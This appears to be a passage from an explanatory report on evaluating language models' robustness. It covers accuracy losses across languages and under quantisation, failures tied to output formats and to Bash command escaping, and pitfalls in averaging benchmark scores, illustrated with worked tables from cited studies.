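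The original test was mostly in English. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) presented a version for other languages in December. According to Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), an automated French news summary of the results, the study tested six systems on 213 business scenarios in nine languages. The scenarios kept the same tasks and business rules in each language.

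All six systems did worse in other languages than in English, by an average of 17 points for accuracy and 11 for conversational experience. The average accuracy gap was 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese. A company that relied on the 17-point average would underestimate accuracy in German and greatly overestimate it in Japanese.

The ranking of the systems also changed between English and Japanese. The success rate of Cartesia Managed Agents fell from 86% in English to 32% in Japanese, and that of ElevenAgents fell from 79% to 26%. A version of Gemini 3.8 Live had the highest success rate in Japanese, at 50%. Yet ElevenAgents had the most consistent conversational experience across languages, so an agent can hold a pleasant conversation and still fail at the caller's task.

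Cartesia succeeded in all nine languages on only 7% of scenarios. Since it succeeded on 32% in Japanese, about a quarter of all scenarios worked in Japanese but failed in at least one other language. Requiring success in all nine languages is a strict test, though. A system with a 90% chance of success in each language would succeed in all nine on only 39% of scenarios if its failures were independent.

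#### Why the Korean and Mandarin calls failed

Mishra and colleagues point out that a score for a whole voice system combines speech recognition errors with language model errors. Ray and colleagues ran 4,500 simulated calls with five configurations of GPT, Gemini and Grok voice models, using the same 150 tasks in six languages. Task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, but it was 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. For the four GPT and Gemini configurations, which attempted each task twice, the gaps were larger, at 9.5 points in Mandarin and 18.8 in Korean. Both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

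Separate counts showed different problems in Korean and Mandarin. Agents failed to respond properly in 46.3% of Korean calls, compared with 27.8% of English ones. In Mandarin, they talked over the caller more often. Agents misused software tools, for example by entering the wrong details in a search, in 49.8% of English calls, 77.4% of Mandarin calls and 84.8% of Korean calls.

Much of the loss occurred when agents tried to look up the caller's account. Korean and Chinese speakers usually give their family name first, and the agents often entered it as the first name. Exact lookups succeeded in 81–85% of English calls, 60–74% of Mandarin calls and 26–56% of Korean calls, depending on the system. These failures are weak evidence of how well a model understands Korean, and a better form for entering names might prevent some of them.

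Names are probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers put the original English names back into 30 Mandarin shopping tasks, GPT's completion rate fell from 36.7% to 20.0%, while Gemini's stayed at 53.3%. GPT's drop amounts to only five calls.

### Why compression can harm one language

Studies of quantised models test some deeper causes. They can compare the same questions in the same language before and after compression.

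One possible cause is tokenisation. Words in less common languages and scripts often split into more tokens, which gives errors more steps in which to build up. Another possible cause is scarce training data. A model trained on little Yoruba has probably learned it less well, so a small disturbance can change more answers.

The compression procedure can also favour English. Some quantisation tools run sample text, called calibration text, through the model and use the results to set how the model's numbers are rounded. GPTQ, for example, rounds some of the numbers and then adjusts the rest to compensate for the error this causes on the calibration text. If all of that text is in English, the tool preserves the calculations that matter for English and may damage those that matter for Korean.

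#### Losses without any calibration text

*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) used a 4-bit method that needs no calibration text, which rules out this last cause. It tested small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models on ten-option exam questions in eight languages. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost; a minus sign means a gain.

| Language | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
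|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | −0.2 |
| Chinese | 0.1 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Russian | 6.7 | 5.6 | 16.1 | −1.6 |
| Japanese | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Hindi | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Swahili | 5.5 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Yoruba | −1.0 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 3.3 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 2.3 |

Even without English calibration, the losses are uneven across languages, but the worst language varies from model to model. Arabic lost 11.4 points in the larger Gemma model and 0.7 in the smaller one. Soualhi suggests that Qwen splits Russian words into too many tokens, but the larger Qwen model did not lose accuracy in Russian. If both Qwen models split text in the same way, as models from one family usually do, token splitting cannot be the full explanation. A company therefore has to test the exact model it plans to use.

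A small loss can hide the fact that a model was already failing in a language before compression. Qwen 3.5 4B lost only 2.1 points in Hindi, but its accuracy before compression was 3.6%, and random guessing would give 10%. A model can score that far below chance if it often replies with something other than one of the ten options, and Soualhi's records show that the compressed models did this. The smaller Qwen model fell from 23.6% to 7.5% in Russian, and part of that loss may also come from unusable replies instead of lost knowledge. A report should give each language's baseline accuracy and number of unusable replies alongside its change in accuracy.

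Soualhi also compared translated questions about everyday physical situations with questions written in the target language. In Swahili, compression lowered the larger Qwen model's score by 11.65 points on the translated questions and by 1 point on those written in Swahili. Soualhi concludes that compression damages the model's ability to connect other languages to reasoning it learned in English. The evidence is thin because, judging from the percentages, each set had only about 100 questions, and the model chose its words partly at random.

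#### English calibration at three bits

Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, tested harsher compression, using GPTQ with English calibration text to reduce the weights of two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits each. For the Qwen2.5 model, perplexity (where lower is better) rose to 1.35 times its original level in English, 1.64 times in French, 3.04 times in Japanese and 4.37 times in Arabic. The Llama 3.2 model showed a similar pattern.

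The accuracy results on Global MMLU are less clear. Guessing on these four-option questions gives 25%, so the last column below shows how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared.

| Model and language | Before | After | Points lost | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 64.7 | 41.8 | 22.9 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5, Japanese | 52.1 | 30.7 | 21.4 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5, Korean | 50.0 | 28.1 | 21.9 | 88% |
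| Llama 3.2, English | 55.5 | 39.9 | 15.6 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2, Japanese | 41.6 | 30.4 | 11.2 | 67% |

After compression, the model lost slightly more points in English than in Japanese or Korean, but its Korean score was barely better than guessing. Whether the harm is "disproportionate" depends on the measure, so testers should publish the scores before and after compression as well as the change.

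In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) tested how the choice of calibration text affects compressed models. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits using eight different sets of calibration text and measured perplexity in ten languages. Calibration text in other languages or mixtures mostly gave lower perplexity than English alone, reducing the average by up to 3.52 points. Each language usually benefited most from calibration text in that language.

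The effect on accuracy was smaller. With GPTQ, Llama averaged 48.9% on Global MMLU after English calibration and 50.5% after calibration in many languages, a difference close to the margin of error. Swahili calibration reduced the average to 44.3%, so replacing English with another single language does not always help. AWQ was less sensitive to the calibration language.

### Two repairs with the same average

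Thomas's proposed remedy shows how an average can hide a choice between languages. It gives the compressed model a separate small correction for each language, trained on 256 text samples in that language. Thomas compared this with a single correction of the same size, trained on a mixture of four languages. The table shows how much of the increase in perplexity each method reversed in the Qwen model.

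| Language | Separate corrections | Shared correction |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 78.8% | 69.9% |
| Japanese | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| Korean | 74.8% | 71.9% |
| French | 38.2% | 54.0% |
| Average | 65.4% | 64.6% |

The averages differ by less than one point, but separate corrections did better in three languages and 16 points worse in French. Thomas suggests that the damage in French resembled the damage in English, which left little for a French correction to learn.

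The 16 points are the difference in the share of compression damage that the two corrections reverse in French, measured in perplexity rather than accuracy. French still did better with its own correction than with no repair. Its perplexity was 10.00 in the original model, 16.39 after compression and 13.95 after the French correction. That correction reversed 2.44 of the 6.39 points of damage, or 38.2%. The shared correction would have lowered perplexity to about 12.9.

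The percentages also make French look like the worst-served language, although Arabic remained further from its original quality. Perplexity was still 1.71 times the original level in Arabic and 1.40 times in French with separate corrections, and about 2.01 and 1.29 times with the shared correction. A tester who judges each approach by its lowest percentage repaired in any language will therefore prefer the shared correction, while one who judges by the most damage remaining will prefer separate corrections.

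The company could raise the average to 69.3% by using the shared correction for French and separate corrections for the other three languages. Because that choice relies on these same results, the company should check it on new text.

### A large model with no significant difference

More reassuringly, Borgersen and Goodwin found that the language of the text used to calibrate compression made no significant difference to performance, after correction for multiple tests. They compressed Llama 3.3 70B with k-quantisation, a common method for running models on personal computers, which gives more bits to the numbers that seem most important on the calibration text. They made versions with English, Norwegian and Malayalam texts at three levels of compression, and tested them all in English and Norwegian on 2,000 points' worth each of multiple-choice and free-form questions. Performance fell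 slightly with each level of compression.

This is useful evidence that English calibration need not harm another language. However, the significance tests compared calibration texts and did not test whether compression harmed Norwegian more than English. They could also have missed small effects, partly because they did not match answers question by question. At 80% accuracy on 2,000 questions, a difference would have to reach about 2.6 points to be significant after that correction.

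The main differences between the four compression studies are as follows:

| Study | Parameters | Bits | Calibration text | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soualhi | About 2 and 4 billion | 4 | None | Eight, in six scripts or more |
| Thomas | 3 billion | 3 | English | Nine, including Arabic and Korean |
| Chimoto and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | 4 | Eight sets | Ten, mostly African |
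| Borgersen and Goodwin | 70 billion | 4 to 2 | English, Norwegian or Malayalam | English and Norwegian |

Bit width alone does not explain the different conclusions. The smallest version of the 70-billion-parameter model was 5.8 times smaller than the original, or less than 3 bits per number, so its compression was about as severe as in Thomas's study.

Model size may explain part of the difference. A larger model has more spare capacity to absorb rounding errors, and Thomas found less damage in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 3 billion. But the choice of languages could matter just as much. Norwegian uses the Latin alphabet and is closely related to English, and in Thomas's results, performance in French and Spanish also dropped only a little more than in English. Borgersen and Goodwin used Malayalam to calibrate the model but did not test how well it answered in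 that language.

Their multiple-choice test also forced the model to choose a valid option, so it could not give the unusable replies that lowered some of Soualhi's scores. They acknowledge that this may have helped the more compressed versions. Automated scores may also miss other damage. Borgersen and Goodwin cite an earlier study by Marchisio and colleagues in which quantisation generally lowered automated scores in other languages by less than 3%, while human judges saw an average drop of 13.1%.

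The results are therefore compatible. They support using k-quantisation on a large model for Norwegian multiple-choice questions, but give little reason to trust it on a small model or in Arabic and Korean. Testing the 70-billion-parameter model in those two languages, with freely written replies, would help separate the effects of model size and language.

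## Finding failures confined to one format

A model can work well in most formats and fail in one, just as it can fail in one language. "Format" can mean three different things:

| What changes | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | The question arrives as a table instead of a sentence | The model misreads the question |
| Requested output format | The answer has to be in JSON instead of a sentence | The reply breaks the format, or the answer itself gets worse |
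| Delivery path | Another program processes the reply before it takes effect | The program damages a correct reply |

Suppose a company plans to send questions as tables, ask for replies in JSON (a text format with labelled fields, such as `{"answer": "B"}`, that most software can read) and add a program to process the replies. It should test these changes one at a time. If it makes all three at once and the score falls, it won't know which one to undo.

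In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues reported that a Llama 2 model's accuracy varied by up to 76 points between prompts that differed only in formatting details such as spacing and separators. This figure is often cited, but it is the largest spread they found, and the model is now long out of date, so it is weak evidence about current models.

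### Scoring every reply twice

The tester runs the same records in every format and saves the full replies. The next steps are:

1. Sort the replies into right, wrong, malformed, refused and cut off. Repeat any request that failed because of a fault in the service.
2. Calculate a strict score, which counts a reply as right only if the answer is right and the format is exactly as requested.
3. Calculate a lenient score, which counts a reply as right if it contains the right answer in any layout. Use the same rules for every format, including the baseline.
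4. Divide both scores by the number of records in the test, not by the number of readable replies.

If a guess is more likely to succeed in one format than in another, the scores also need a correction for chance.

The last step matters because it is easy to accidentally drop parse failures, which are replies from which the scoring program cannot extract an answer. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 records correctly in plain text. When the company asks for JSON, 300 replies do not parse, and 525 of the 700 that do parse are correct.

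| Treatment of the 300 parse failures | Accuracy in JSON | Change from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 525 / 700 = 75% | +5 points |
| Counted as failures | 525 / 1,000 = 52.5% | −17.5 points |

The 5-point gain may not exist even among the readable replies. If the model answered 550 of those 700 records correctly in plain text, its accuracy on them fell from 78.6% to 75%.

Suppose that 160 of the 300 malformed replies contain the right answer. The lenient score is then 68.5%, a loss of only 1.5 points. The other 16 points of the strict loss come from right answers that the company's software cannot read. A better parser or a clearer instruction might recover them.

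#### A fall caused almost entirely by format

Xu and Wu found a similar pattern in their comparison of GPT models. Their instruction-following test, IFBench, has a strict check and a lenient one, which ignores some differences in surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under the strict check and by 0.04 points under the lenient one. The counts show where the strict loss came from:

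| Reply | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,696 | 9,111 | −585 |
| Wrong | 4,528 | 4,534 | +6 |
| Format failure | 771 | 1,352 | +581 |
| Refusal | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Total | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |

Formatting also accounts for most of the 1.9-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which shrinks to about 0.7 points under the lenient check.

Which score matters depends on who or what reads the reply. A person might not notice the change in GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, but a program that needs the exact format would fail more often.

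#### A readable verdict in unreadable JSON

*EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on twelve recruitment tasks in Chinese. In one task, the model reads a CV and a job description, then returns JSON with a verdict on whether the candidate fits and an explanation. The scoring program could decode the JSON in only 298 of 872 replies (34%) from the Chinese model MiniMax-M3, compared with at least 97.8% for each of the other models. But when Yang and colleagues searched the text of MiniMax-M3's replies directly, they found a single clear verdict in all 872.

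| Scoring of MiniMax-M3's verdicts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 237 of 872 | 27.2% |
| Lenient | 611 of 872 | 70.1% |
| Malformed replies dropped | 237 of 298 | 79.5% |

MiniMax-M3 came last under strict scoring, almost 33 points behind the next model. Under lenient scoring it would have come ninth, even if every unreadable reply from the other models had contained the right verdict. Dropping the malformed replies overstates its accuracy, because it was right more often in the replies that parsed than in those that did not.

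The failure was also specific to this task. MiniMax-M3 scored close to at least one other model on every other task that required JSON. One possible reason is that this task puts a long explanation inside the JSON, where a single misplaced quotation mark can make the whole reply unreadable. The overall benchmark score mostly hides the problem because the verdict makes up half of the task's score, and the task makes up a twelfth of the overall score. The 42.9-point gap between strict and lenient scoring therefore changes the overall score by only 1.8 points.

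Some format rules are harder to relax. In another task, the models ranked jobs for a candidate, and a list scored zero unless it contained every job exactly once. GLM-5.3 broke this rule in 43 of 361 cases and scored 84.9. Without those 43 lists it would have scored 96.4, close to the best model's 97.2. To score more leniently, we would have to decide how much an incomplete list is worth. If the employer only looks at the top five jobs, a missing job at the bottom may not matter.

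Yang and colleagues left two refusals by MiniMax-M3 out of its scores on other tasks. Counting them as failures would have lowered each affected score by less than 0.1 points.

#### Errors in the lenient score

A lenient scorer can work better in some formats than in others. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had this problem in *The Format Tax*, when they compared plain text with two data formats, JSON and XML, and two document formats, Markdown and LaTeX. On competition mathematics, their first grading program rejected right answers over trivial differences, such as "10%" where the answer key had "10".

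A language model then checked whether each answer matched the key. It accepted answers that the grading program had rejected in 3.3% of plain-text replies, 4.4% of JSON replies and 10.5% of Markdown replies. The average loss from requesting a format shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the grading program's errors. A tester can catch such errors by reading a sample of rejected replies in each format.

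Lenient rules can also accept wrong answers. In one reply that Lee and colleagues examined, the final answer was 1, but the program marked the reply correct because the right answer, −2, appeared earlier in the text.

### Replaying the same reply

The delivery path can turn a correct reply into a failure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *QuoteBench*, using models that write commands for Bash, a program that coding agents often use to control a computer. Bash gives some characters a special meaning, such as the dollar sign, which can mark the name of a variable. If a command passes through Bash twice, as can happen when an agent works on a remote computer, the first pass may alter characters intended for the second. A command that should write "costs $5" to a file might write only "costs", because Bash looks for a variable named 5 and finds nothing.

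QuoteBench has 56 tasks, such as writing an exact text to a file, and 42 of them contain awkward characters. The grader checks the final result, such as the file's contents, so any command that works gets credit. Checking only whether Bash reports an error would miss many failures, because between 23% and 47% of the failed commands, depending on the set-up, finished without reporting one.

In an ordinary comparison, the tester tells the model how its command will run and then runs it that way. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 53 tasks (94.6%) when its commands ran directly and 51 (91.1%) when they went through the extra pass, a gap of −3.6 points. That looks like a minor effect. A fixed-reply replay shows what lies behind it:

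1. Tell the model that its command will run directly, and save its reply to each task.
2. Run the saved replies directly and grade the results.
3. Run exactly the same replies through the extra pass and grade the results again.
4. Tell the model about the extra pass, collect new replies and run them through it.

Li and colleagues also ran the new replies directly, which gives four scores for GPT-5.6 Sol:

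| The model expected | Run directly | Run through the extra pass |
|---|---|---|
| Direct running | 94.6% | 30.4% |
| The extra pass | 55.4% | 91.1% |

Nothing changes between steps 2 and 3 except the path, so the extra pass caused the entire fall of 64.3 points. In step 4, the model adapted its commands and scored 60.7 points higher. The two effects add up to the original gap:

−64.3 + 60.7 = −3.6.

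The second effect comes from comparing different replies, with only one per task, so it includes some sampling noise, but noise could hardly explain a rise of 34 tasks out of 56. Li and colleagues point out that studies of prompt format such as Sclar and colleagues' cannot separate the two effects, because each new prompt produces new replies.

The sizes of the two effects also depend on the order of the changes. If the tester switches to the new replies first, the score falls by 39.3 points when they run directly, then rises by 35.7 when they go through the pass they were written for. The total is again −3.6. The figures −64.3 and +60.7 are the right ones for a company that wants to know what would happen if someone added the extra pass without telling the model.

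Results for all eight models, in points:

| Model | Effect of the extra pass | Effect of telling the model | Gap in an ordinary comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −64.3 | +60.7 | −3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −66.1 | +58.9 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −71.4 | +60.7 | −10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −73.2 | +55.4 | −17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −64.3 | +30.4 | −33.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −67.9 | +30.4 | −37.5 |
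| Qwen3.5-27B | −55.4 | 0.0 | −55.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −58.9 | −5.4 | −64.3 |

The extra pass severely damaged every model's commands. The models differed much more in how well they adapted to the damage than in how severe it was. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one task fewer than Gemini 3.5 Flash when commands ran directly, but 18 more in the ordinary test with the extra pass.

A smaller gap can also be misleading. When Claude Opus 4.8 moved from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, the gap shrank from −48.2 to −3.6 points, while the damage from an unannounced extra pass grew from −58.9 to −67.9. The model had become better at adapting to the pass, but its ordinary commands were no safer.

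The fix is in the software around the model. When that software correctly escaped special characters before the extra pass, all 448 saved replies gave the same result as when they ran directly. The same kind of error occurs with JSON. Pasting the commands into a JSON field without escaping lowered scores by 51.8 to 66.1 points, while using a standard JSON tool did not lower them.

These results do not measure how often such failures happen in practice, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that were likely to cause trouble. Even so, scores fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points on the 14 tasks without awkward text, and sending the commands through a real remote connection gave almost the same results as the simulated pass. Six models that used their vendors' own command tools did much better, scoring between 10.0 points lower and 2.6 points higher than when commands were run directly.

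### Unreadable replies or worse answers

Researchers disagree about why a requested output format lowers scores. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, attributes much of the effect to parse failures. Mehta put the same questions from seven tests to four models in five prompt templates, including plain text and JSON, and collected 140,000 replies. The index is the difference between a model's accuracy under its best and worst templates. Averaged over the tests, it was 76.3 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2.4 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

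Phi-4 did especially badly when the template asked for JSON without Markdown. It began 85.3% of its replies with a Markdown code marker. Only 2.8% of the replies were readable, and 0.7% were correct. Across all combinations of model, test and template, the share of readable replies correlated with accuracy at 0.825. After adjusting for model, test and template, a 10-point rise in that share went with an 8.2-point rise in accuracy.

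Part of this link follows from the scoring rule, because every unreadable reply counts as wrong. If a model gave the right answer in 82% of its readable replies whatever the format, the results would show the same 8.2-point rise. So the study shows that parse failures lower strict scores, but not whether the unreadable replies contained right answers. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, although one template asked for reasoning before the answer, so some failures may be replies that were cut off. The EHR-Bench parser accepts JSON with a code marker, so it might have been able to read some of Phi-4's replies.

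Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the prompt asked for a specific format, even when the grader ignored the format of the answer. They tested six freely downloadable models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Average accuracy was 61.5% in plain text and 57.3% when the prompt asked for one of the four formats.

They then turned on constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would break the required format. The share of valid replies rose from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell slightly, to 55.7%. If parse failures had caused the loss in accuracy, accuracy should have risen with the share of valid replies. Asking for a format seems to have made the answers worse even without constrained decoding.

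The small average also hides larger changes in individual answers. About 24% of the answers that were right in plain text became wrong when the prompt requested a format. If that rate holds across the three tests, gains of about 11 points partly offset losses of about 15. Some of these flips are probably sampling noise.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a format request changes how much a model works out in its reply. Structured replies were shorter than plain ones in 71% of cases, and right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. Asking for LaTeX also lowered an automated judge's ratings of five models' writing by 4.8 to 15.7 points, and stripping out the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference.

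The two studies are compatible because they measure different parts of the loss. Mehta's strict scoring counts both unreadable replies and wrong answers as failures, while Lee and colleagues' lenient scoring counts mainly wrong answers. The tasks also differ, since a short multiple-choice answer involves little reasoning that a format could disrupt, whereas a mathematics problem may need a page of working. Rescoring Mehta's replies leniently would show how much of the 76-point range for Phi-4 came from layout alone.

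Whether constrained decoding appears to help can depend on the choice of score. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points under lenient scoring. But if valid replies were right as often as invalid ones, it would have raised strict accuracy from about 32% to 51%. A company whose software rejects malformed replies would then have good reason to use it.

#### Newer models and one failing format

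Lee and colleagues tested four commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format, but the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Losses from format requests are therefore avoidable, although four models are too few to show that newer commercial models generally avoid them.

GPT-5.4 nano, however, had a severe failure that depended on the format. The table shows changes in its mathematics accuracy from 88.9% in plain text:

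| Format | Requested in the prompt | Enforced by constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | −0.5 | +2.2 |
| XML | −2.7 | −59.4 |
| Markdown | −0.6 | −8.9 |
| LaTeX | −2.3 | −28.7 |

With XML enforced, the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder about solving the problem by algebra instead of solving it. On one of the same XML prompts, GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced JSON but not on other enforced formats. A company that tested only JSON would have concluded that enforcing a format was harmless.

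### Valid replies with the wrong content

A model's output can remain valid while its accuracy falls sharply. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries in JSON. Every reply was valid, whether the prompt only asked for the format or constrained decoding enforced it. But the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with constrained decoding. In 102 of the 104 incorrect entries, only the duration was wrong. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking, which a calendar program would accept.

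Ray also gave three small models 1,000 simple problems each. Ray's published rates imply the following split, in percent of replies:

| Reply | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid format | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Right answer, invalid format | 7.7 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, valid format | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Wrong answer, invalid format | 30.8 | 0 |

The strict score fell only slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%, but the failures became much harder to spot. When JSON was only requested, software could detect 38.5% of the replies as invalid and ask again or alert a person, but once JSON was enforced, nearly all the failures looked like normal replies. The share of wrong answers in valid format is therefore worth reporting separately.

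Enforcing the format can also improve accuracy. It did so for SmolLM2, one of the three models, because that model had followed the format so poorly unaided. Ray's "constraint tax" counts such gains as zero, so an average of the taxes would overstate the harm.

Larger models also put wrong content into valid JSON. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract facts from documents and transcripts into JSON. GPT-5.4 followed the required structure in 99.3% of replies, but only 79.8% of its values were right, and 46.9% of its replies were right in every detail. The scoring is strict: "United States" counts as wrong if the key has "American", and so do correct items in the wrong order. There was no plain-text version for comparison, so these errors may have nothing to do with JSON. They do show that even strong models' replies need to be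 checked for content as well as format.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If a format request disrupts a model's reasoning, the obvious remedy is to let the model solve the problem before it formats the answer. Lee and colleagues tried this by requesting a plain answer, then making a second request to convert it. This significantly raised accuracy over a single request for a formatted answer in 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format, and lowered it in two. Letting the model reason before writing the formatted reply helped in 43 combinations but hurt in 11.

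Ray found a similar benefit in a smaller test of four small models. The models gave right answers in valid JSON 26.8% of the time when constrained decoding enforced the format from the start, and 40.7% when they solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards. The two-step method takes longer and uses roughly twice as many tokens, so it may not suit a live phone agent.

The two-step method can also fail in a single format. On logic puzzles, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by 1 point over plain text, averaged across all formats and prompts. With a prompt that described the format but gave no examples, the model gained 3.5 to 3.7 points in JSON, XML and Markdown but lost 36.3 in LaTeX. Adding examples to the same prompt turned the LaTeX loss into a gain of 3.3 points.

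## Averaging over tasks, models and kinds of perturbation

A large robustness test produces a table with a cell for every combination of model, task and perturbation. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI agents on two sets of tasks with twelve kinds of altered input, which makes 240 cells. To report one number per model, the tester has to choose how to combine them, and each choice answers a different question:

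| Choice | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Weight every record equally | How much did the average answer in this test change? |
| Weight every task equally | How much did the average task change? |
| Weight by traffic | How much will the average request from our users change? |
| Drop in points | How many more requests in a hundred will fail? |
| Relative drop | What share of the original score is gone? |
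| Drop corrected for chance | What share of the advantage over guessing is gone? |
| Mean over perturbations | What should we expect from this mix of changes? |
| Worst perturbation | How bad can it get? |

### Large tasks and small ones

An average over all records gives a task with 900 records nine times the weight of a task with 100. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) point to ARC-Easy, a science test in which biology questions outweigh geography, physics and chemistry. A model that is good at biology can score well on this test despite being weak in other subjects. When the researchers removed questions that were too similar to others, accuracy changed significantly on the most unbalanced tests and hardly at all on the balanced ones.

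They recommend publishing a second number, Harmony, alongside accuracy. Harmony weights each group of questions by its size, reduces that weight if the group's accuracy is far from the overall mean, and measures how evenly the weights are spread, from 0 to 1.

The Harmony formula gives odd results in simple cases. A model that scores 80% on each of two groups, which make up 90% and 10% of the test, performs equally well on both, but its Harmony is only 0.47. A model that scores 90% on one group and 50% on another of equal size has a Harmony of 1, the best possible value, because both scores are 20 points from the mean. Reporting each group's accuracy avoids both problems.

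### A ranking that reverses when results are pooled

Suppose we test two models on the same two kinds of perturbation, but in different proportions. The table shows how many originally correct answers each model kept.

| | Typos | Rewording | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |
| Model B | 95 of 100 (95%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |

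Model B scores higher than model A on both typos and rewording, yet A's pooled score is 22.5 points higher. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because rewording is harder than typos for both models and made up nine tenths of B's cases but only a tenth of A's. If both models' scores are weighted the same way, B leads by between 5 and 10 points, whatever the weights. With equal weights for typos and rewording, A scores 70% and B scores 77.5%.

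Testing every model on the same records and perturbations keeps comparisons fair, but it sometimes means leaving out tasks. Xu and colleagues could complete all twelve alterations for only 25 of the 79 tasks in one of their benchmarks, so they reported those 25. Their scores therefore don't describe the full benchmark.

Measures such as "share of correct answers kept" can mislead when used to compare models, because each model is scored only on the records it got right at baseline. Even on a common test, one model's set may include more fragile records. The tester can instead divide by all records, or compare the models only on records that both got right at baseline.

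### Points, percentages and guessing

Xu and colleagues used APEX-Agents, which contains work from banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, where agents operate ordinary software. They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the description of the tools by removing information, adding irrelevant material or inserting errors. The averages over ten models were as follows:

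| Benchmark | Original input | Altered input | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 21.8% |
| Toolathlon | 25.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 26.4% |

Scores fell by more points on APEX-Agents but by a larger proportion on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues compare the proportional drops because one benchmark gives partial credit and the other grades each attempt only as a pass or a fail.

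The percentage drop also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after it is calculated. The average score of the ten models fell by 26.4%, while the average of their individual percentage drops is 29.9%. The second figure is higher because models with low scores tended to lose the largest shares of their scores, and these models contribute little to the average score.

Percentage drops are also unstable when the starting score is low. Qwen3.8-Max solved 3 of the 25 Toolathlon tasks with the original input (a score of 12.0) and scored 7.1 with altered input, a drop of about 41%. If it had solved one fewer original task, the drop would have been 11%, and if it had solved one more, 56%. Each model attempted each original task only once.

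#### Correcting for chance

To allow for guessing, as in Thomas's results for compressed models, the tester subtracts the chance score (25% on a four-option test):

share of ability kept = (perturbed score − chance) / (baseline score − chance).

The correction can change which models look robust. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms in three tests and ran 23 models on them. On MMLU, they found a strong positive correlation (0.84) between a model's size and the number of points it lost, and concluded that larger models can be more fragile. Their results for a small and a large model from each of four families give a different picture:

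| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |
| Ministral 8B | 61.7 | 7.6 | 21% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0 | 9.4 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |

The larger model lost more points in three of the four pairs, but it lost a smaller share of its advantage in three pairs and about the same share in the fourth. Much of the apparent fragility of large models on this test comes from their larger initial advantage.

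The correction becomes unreliable when a model's baseline score is close to the guessing rate. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% and lost 0.9 points, which is 129% of its advantage over guessing. Testers should therefore calculate such shares only for models above a minimum baseline score.

Some of the loss may also come from the synonyms. In an example from Kostić and colleagues, the answer "Hierarchy of needs" becomes "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory.

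#### An audit of published rankings

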